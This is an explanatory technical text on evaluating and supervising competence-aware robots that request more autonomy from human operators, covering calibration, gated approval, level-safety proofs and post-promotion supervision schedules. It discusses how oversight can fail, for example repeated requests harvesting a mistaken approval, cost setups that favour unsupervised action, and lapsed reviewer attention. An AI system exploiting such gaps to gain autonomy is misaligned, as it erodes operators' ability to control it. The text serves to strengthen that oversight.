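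Wang and Zhou (2026) avoided this problem in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about 45 each, in cars with driver assistance, and kept the training drivers separate from the test drivers in every model test. The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues gives a reason to do the same with robots. Novices stepped in early and experts waited, so a profile trained only on experts could do badly with a novice, and a random split would hide that weakness.

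The test records should also be later than the training records, because a request for more autonomy is about future crossings. The strictest test uses later crossings by operators who are not in the training data. If the robot will only ever work with A and B, the designers can instead test each person's profile on that person's later responses. In either case, they should use the test records only once, because repeatedly adjusting the profile until it scores well on those records turns them into training data.

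### Log loss, calibration and correlation

Suppose the designers test the profile on 200 later crossings under a new operator. They group the crossings by predicted override rate and compare each prediction with what happened. The numbers are invented:

| Predicted override rate | Crossings | Expected overrides | Actual overrides | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.04 |
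| 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.60 |

In a reliability table like this one, a calibrated profile would have nearly equal numbers in the first and last columns. Three rows are close, but in the second row the operator stopped more than twice as many crossings as predicted. If the true rate were 0.10, 12 or more overrides would occur by chance about one time in 300.

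The error matters because the predicted rate of 0.10 is below the limit of 0.15, while the actual rate of 0.24 is above it. The robot would ask to cross alone in situations where this operator stops almost one crossing in four. The weighted average of the gaps between predicted and actual rates is only 0.045, so designers who looked only at that average could miss the problem.

The profile's log loss on these crossings is 0.41, compared with 0.49 for always predicting the overall override rate of 0.19. Replacing 0.10 with 0.24 in the second row would lower the loss to 0.39, though the designers would need fresh data to confirm the improvement.

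Log loss heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. The unpenalised logistic regression put the chance of an override in heavy traffic with a poor view at 0.0000003. One override there would add 15 to the sum, or 0.075 to the average over 200 crossings, which is nearly all of the profile's advantage over the constant. If the prediction were exactly zero, as the raw count gives after five clean runs, a single override would make the loss infinite.

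The Matthews correlation coefficient needs yes-or-no predictions. If the profile predicts an override whenever the probability is above 0.5, it does so only in the last row, where it is right 12 times and wrong 8 times. It misses the other 26 overrides:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{12 \times 154 - 8 \times 26}{\sqrt{20 \times 38 \times 162 \times 180}} = 0.35$$

Correcting the second row would leave this score unchanged, so designers who compare a probability with a limit need the reliability table as well.

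Designers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) studied assistive devices that predict a user's next everyday action. Recalibration reduced the mismatch between confidence and correctness about tenfold without changing accuracy. Their device acts only when its calibrated confidence is high. A robot that applies a limit of 0.15 likewise needs calibrated probabilities.

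### Level-optimality

These scores measure predictions. To measure decisions, Basich and colleagues use level-optimality, the share of states in which the robot's plan uses the best level of autonomy:

$$\text{level-optimality} = \frac{\text{number of states where } \pi^*(s) = (a, \chi(s,a))}{\text{number of states}}$$

Here $\pi^*(s)$ is the action and level that the current plan selects in state $s$, and $\chi(s,a)$ is the robot's competence. Competence depends on the operator's true response distribution, $\lambda_H$, so calculating the score requires knowing that distribution. The researchers know it in simulation because they wrote the operator's rules, but nobody knows it on a real campus.

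The score also depends on which states are counted. The papers report it for all states, for states the robot has visited and for states it can reach under its current plan. In the 2021 simulation by Basich and colleagues, the robot scored about 93% across all states before it had learned anything about crosswalks and doors, because most of the campus had no obstacles and the robot could already travel alone there.

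Every state with a wrong level also lowers level-optimality by the same amount, even though some errors are more dangerous than others. If the robot hands over control at a crosswalk it could manage, the operator has to do some extra work, but if it crosses alone where the operator would have stopped it, someone could get hurt.

A real robot needs a substitute measure, such as the average cost per trip on routes fixed in advance, with the operator's work included in the cost. This can show whether a new profile is better than the old one, but not how far either is from the best.

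### Whether the robot can do the task

A profile that predicts operators perfectly can still belong to a robot that crosses badly. If the operator is watching a phone, the profile will correctly predict silence. Designers therefore need records of what happened on the street, which they can compare with the overrides:

| Outcome | No override | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Wide safety margin | Supports crossing alone | The operator had another reason, or saw something the sensors missed |
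| Narrow safety margin | The operator missed the danger or tolerated it | The operator and the sensors agree that the crossing was risky |

The lower left cell matters most when the robot asks to cross alone, because it contains problems that the feedback profile doesn't show. The safety margin could be the shortest time to collision during the crossing, where time to collision is the distance to a vehicle divided by its closing speed. A van 30 metres away that approaches at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. Designers should also compare contacts, sudden stops, time spent in the road, and whether the robot reached the far kerb without help.

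These records have to continue past the override. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, so a log that ended with the takeover would usually have missed the most dangerous moment. When the driver braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

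The moment of takeover can also be unclear. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to do so before the assistance disengaged. A robot's log should therefore include both the time of the operator's first input and the time control passed to them.

The researchers also had to remove takeovers that didn't reflect dissatisfaction with how the car followed its lane. They left out those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and those where the context was unclear, and kept 6,206 for this analysis. A robot's designers need the reason field to filter out interventions that don't reflect dissatisfaction with the robot's work.

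Outcome records cannot show how a crossing would have ended if the operator had not stopped it. They are most informative about the crossings the operator allowed, which are also the ones the robot asks to make alone.

### How the robot asks

A competence-aware robot changes its autonomy profile through gated exploration, a procedure in which it must get a person's permission before trying a new level. It works as follows for each situation:

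1. The robot lists the levels it may already use and those next to them. From verified autonomy, for example, it can consider supervised autonomy but not jump to crossing alone.
2. It estimates the expected cost of each level on the list and draws one at random, with cheaper levels more likely.
3. If it already has permission for that level, nothing changes.
4. Otherwise it asks the operator, and adds the level to the autonomy profile only if the answer is yes.

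Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that is allowed to overtake only under supervision. It learns that a human is very unlikely to override it by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the human agrees, the car still needs supervision to overtake at night.

The drawing in step 2 uses a softmax, which converts costs into probabilities:

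$$P(l) = \frac{e^{-q(l)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{-q(l')}}$$

The sum covers every level on the list, and $q(l)$ is the expected cost of acting at level $l$. Suppose the campus robot may use every level except unsupervised autonomy. With the navigation experiment's costs and the Bayesian override rates, and assuming that the operator refuses requests as often as they override, the probabilities are:

| Level | Cost, heavy traffic, clear view | Chance of drawing it | Cost, light traffic, poor view | Chance of drawing it |
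|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | Below 0.001 | 10 | Below 0.001 |
| Verified | 3.9 | 0.02 | 8.5 | Below 0.001 |
| Supervised | 2.4 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.997 |

The robot would propose to cross alone more often where the operator stops half of its crossings than where the operator has never stopped one. Overrides raise the penalty for supervised crossings, while crossing alone appears to have none because nobody is there to object. Designers can correct this by adding a penalty for each unsupervised crossing that the operator would have stopped. If that penalty is 30 and the override rate is $p$, the expected penalty is $30p$ for crossing alone and $1 + 10p$ for crossing under supervision, so crossing alone has the lower penalty only if $p$ is below 0.05.

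The result also depends on the units of cost. If the designers divided all the costs by ten, the chance that the robot would propose crossing alone in heavy traffic would fall from 0.90 to 0.35, although the ranking of the levels would stay the same.

In their 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues made the draw more even. Each level has a score that rises by its softmax probability whenever the robot passes it over, up to a maximum of 1, and returns to 0 when the robot draws it. The robot draws levels in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$, so no candidate is more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. This prevents the robot from neglecting a level that looks slightly worse than the others, but it also makes the draw a poor guide to whether a level is suitable, so the robot's safety depends almost entirely on the operator's answer.

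### What the safety property covers

Basich and colleagues call a robot level-safe if every level it may use in a situation is one that the operator would allow there:

$$\kappa(s,a) \subseteq \kappa_H(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

$\kappa_H$ is the operator's list of acceptable levels. The paper proves that a robot that starts level-safe and uses gated exploration stays level-safe. The robot can gain a level only when the operator says yes, and the operator says yes only to levels in $\kappa_H$, so the robot's list stays within the operator's.

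Level-safety is a weaker property than it sounds. The paper defines $\kappa_H$ as the levels that the operator will allow with nonzero probability. If an operator approves a dangerous level once by mistake, that level was in $\kappa_H$ by definition, and the robot still counts as level-safe.

If a robot repeatedly asks for more autonomy, the operator is likely to approve a request by mistake. An operator who wrongly says yes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 requests. After a refusal, the robot should therefore wait until it has a set amount of new evidence before it asks for the same level of autonomy again.

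The proof also assumes that the operator's list never changes. If B becomes stricter after a near miss, the robot may still hold permissions that B would no longer give. Gated exploration only adds levels, so designers need a separate rule for removing them.

Under a second theorem, the robot will eventually use the best level in every situation if three further conditions hold. Every situation must keep producing feedback, the robot must stop exploring when further responses have almost no expected value, and a path of acceptable levels must connect its starting level to the best one. An operator might be happy to let the robot cross alone but refuse to stand and watch it. If the robot is limited to verified autonomy, that refusal blocks the path, and the robot can never ask for the level the operator would have accepted. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends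 the framework's guarantees to several different operators.

### What evidence a request needs

The published experiments did not test how people answer these requests. In the 2022 simulations, limits of 0.15 and 0.05 on the override rate replaced the operator's answer. An operator might agree because the request comes at a busy moment, or refuse because of one bad crossing last week.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate for robots using random approvals, and also left tests with people for later. With the gate in place, the software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the gate, every such request went ahead. This confirms that the software enforces approval decisions, but the test did not measure whether people make good ones.

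Two recent proposals set out what should happen before a person approves more autonomy for a robot. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that being able to do a task does not give a robot permission to do it. Under their scheme, each permission covers one identified robot, one type of task and one site. For a robot that works with conditional autonomy around people in an institution, they suggest requiring at least 400 supervised hours, at most 0.25 interventions attributable to the robot per 100 hours, and no unresolved serious incidents. The robot must also follow its prescribed fallback steps in at least 98% of cases.

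A 400-hour test is too short to show reliably that a robot meets the target of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That target allows one intervention during the test. If interventions occur independently, a robot with one could still have a true rate as high as 1.19 per 100 hours, by the one-sided 95% limit. Even with none, the limit is 0.75, three times the target. A robot with a true rate of one intervention per 100 hours would pass about 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.25, a robot would need about 1,200 hours without any intervention. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that should be revised in light of deployment evidence.

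Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a similar scheme for software agents, which earn autonomy separately for each skill. An agent gains more autonomy only if people rarely correct it, and do so less often than three test periods earlier, and a person has authorised the change. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude the best agents, because an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago cannot be corrected less often now.

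Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend occasional seeded checks, in which the reviewer sees cases with known faults. A campus robot's operator could judge ten recordings of near misses and pass by catching at least eight. An operator who catches 90% of near misses would pass 93% of the time, while one who catches half would pass 5% of the time.

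A request from the campus robot should therefore name the situation and the level of autonomy it wants to use there. It should also give the numbers of crossings and overrides, the reliability table, the narrowest safety margins, and the operator's score on the recordings. The 200 test crossings above could support a request for the situations in the first row of the reliability table, where the new operator stopped four crossings in 100. The situations in the second row should get more supervision.

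### Results in simulation and on a physical robot

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* tests the procedure on a simulated campus delivery robot, under conditions that meet the procedure's assumptions. When the robot repeated the same delivery, it needed about 275 feedback signals to use the best level of autonomy in almost every state it could reach. Across all states, the share in which it used the best level stopped rising at about 90%. When each delivery had a random start and destination, that share came close to 100%, but this took 450 deliveries and about 375 signals.

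On the repeated delivery, the robot's use of each level changed a great deal:

| Level used | Delivery 0 | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | None | 50% | None | None |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

The robot first asked for approval, then moved on to supervised trials, and ended up using only manual control and unsupervised operation. The expected cost of the delivery rose in the early trips, then fell steadily. In the same paper's overtaking problem, a car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, most of them from its first 20 attempts.

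In 2022, Basich and colleagues compared a competence-aware car with one that always drove under supervision and relied on a person to override it. On a fixed route, the competence-aware car had clearly lower costs after fewer than 40 signals. On random routes, it needed the person less and less, while the other car was overridden at a constant rate. Learning was slower in the overtaking problem, taking just over 100 signals, which the researchers attribute to the stricter limit of 0.05.

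All of these operators were software that followed written rules with a fixed share of random responses. They did not get bored or grow to trust the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that simulated operators can give misleading results even about which learning method is best, because the ranking of methods depended on the operator's rule. The signal counts therefore indicate what the algorithm can do with well-behaved feedback, but not how long a robot would need with people.

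In their 2021 test with push and pull doors, Basich and colleagues used a physical robot, a TurtleBot3. The test shows that the method can run outside a simulator and learn from a few responses. But it involved one start, one destination and a simple rule about doors, and they report no repeated runs or requests to work unsupervised.

### Situations that stop producing labels

A robot that learns well gets less feedback. In the overtaking problem of *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, the car ended up taking only unsupervised actions, so it no longer received feedback from the operator and its level-optimality stopped rising at about 90%. It had visited the remaining states too rarely to learn about them, or not at all.

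The campus robot will lose labels in two ways. If it expects trouble at a crosswalk, it may choose another route and never find out whether it was right. If it gets permission to cross alone, it will cross often but with nobody there to object. An unsupervised car can still get a few labels from a passenger, but a delivery robot carries no passengers, so its unsupervised runs are not evidence of acceptance.

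Planned visits to situations the robot avoids can supply the missing labels. For example, the new robot predicts an override at half of its supervised crossings, which gives each crossing an expected cost of 6, so it prefers a detour that costs 5. The designers could still send it across ten times. If its estimate is right, the ten crossings should cost 10 more in total than ten detours, and one manual crossing also costs 10. If the operator overrides only one crossing in five, the expected cost per crossing is 3, and the ten crossings should save 20 compared with the detours. If the designers think the crossing might be dangerous, the robot can ask for approval first.

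### A schedule for returning to supervision

After a promotion, the operator still has to watch some of the crossings, because changes in the operator, the robot or the street could raise the override rate. Suppose the robot crosses alone 20 times a day in light traffic with a clear view. The override rate in these conditions was 0.05 when the robot got permission to cross alone, and the designers want to notice if it rises to 0.30.

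They can collect supervised crossings in blocks of 16 and raise an alarm if a block contains three or more overrides. With independent responses, the chance of an alarm is:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid p) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{16}{k} p^k (1-p)^{16-k}$$

This is 0.90 if the rate has risen to 0.30, and 0.04 if it is still 0.05. How soon the alarm comes depends on the share of crossings that the operator watches:

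| Share supervised | Days to complete a block | Crossings made alone that the operator would have stopped | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 4 | 3.2 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 43 | 2 |
| 1 in 20 | 16 | 91 | 1 |

The third column applies to one block that begins just after the rate has risen to 0.30. If the operator watches one crossing in ten, then before the block is complete the robot will make about 43 unsupervised crossings that the operator would have stopped. This may be tolerable if the operator objects to hesitation at the kerb, but not if they object to near misses. Outcomes should be recorded for every crossing, supervised or not, so that the operator returns immediately after a near miss.

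A smaller rise takes longer to find. If the rate goes from 0.05 to 0.15, each block has only a 44% chance of raising the alarm, so finding the rise would take about 18 days on average at one crossing in ten.

A sensible schedule would start with frequent checks and then reduce them. The operator could watch half the crossings in the first week after a promotion, a quarter during the next month, and one in ten after that. The schedule should restart after a software update or when a new operator takes over.

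The software should choose the supervised crossings at random. If operators watch only when it suits them, the sample may consist of quiet, sunny afternoons. Basich and colleagues note that operators who have not watched for a while may respond differently from those who supervise all day. A high override rate in the first few checks may therefore partly reflect lost familiarity, so the log should record how long it has been since the operator last supervised the robot. The near-miss recordings should continue after promotion, because a distracted operator would never set off the alarm.

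When an alarm comes, the robot should go back to supervised crossings immediately and ask again once it has new evidence. Eide and Holt propose automatic demotion, as do Weber and Taneja, with a person's approval needed only for moving up. A false alarm then adds some days of supervision, but if the robot had to wait for someone to confirm a real alarm, it would keep crossing alone in the meantime.

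The schedule cannot provide protection in rare situations. If heavy traffic and a poor view coincide once every ten days, a block of 16 takes 160 days to complete, even if the operator watches every crossing. The robot should stay under supervision in such situations, or ask for approval each time, however good its record looks.
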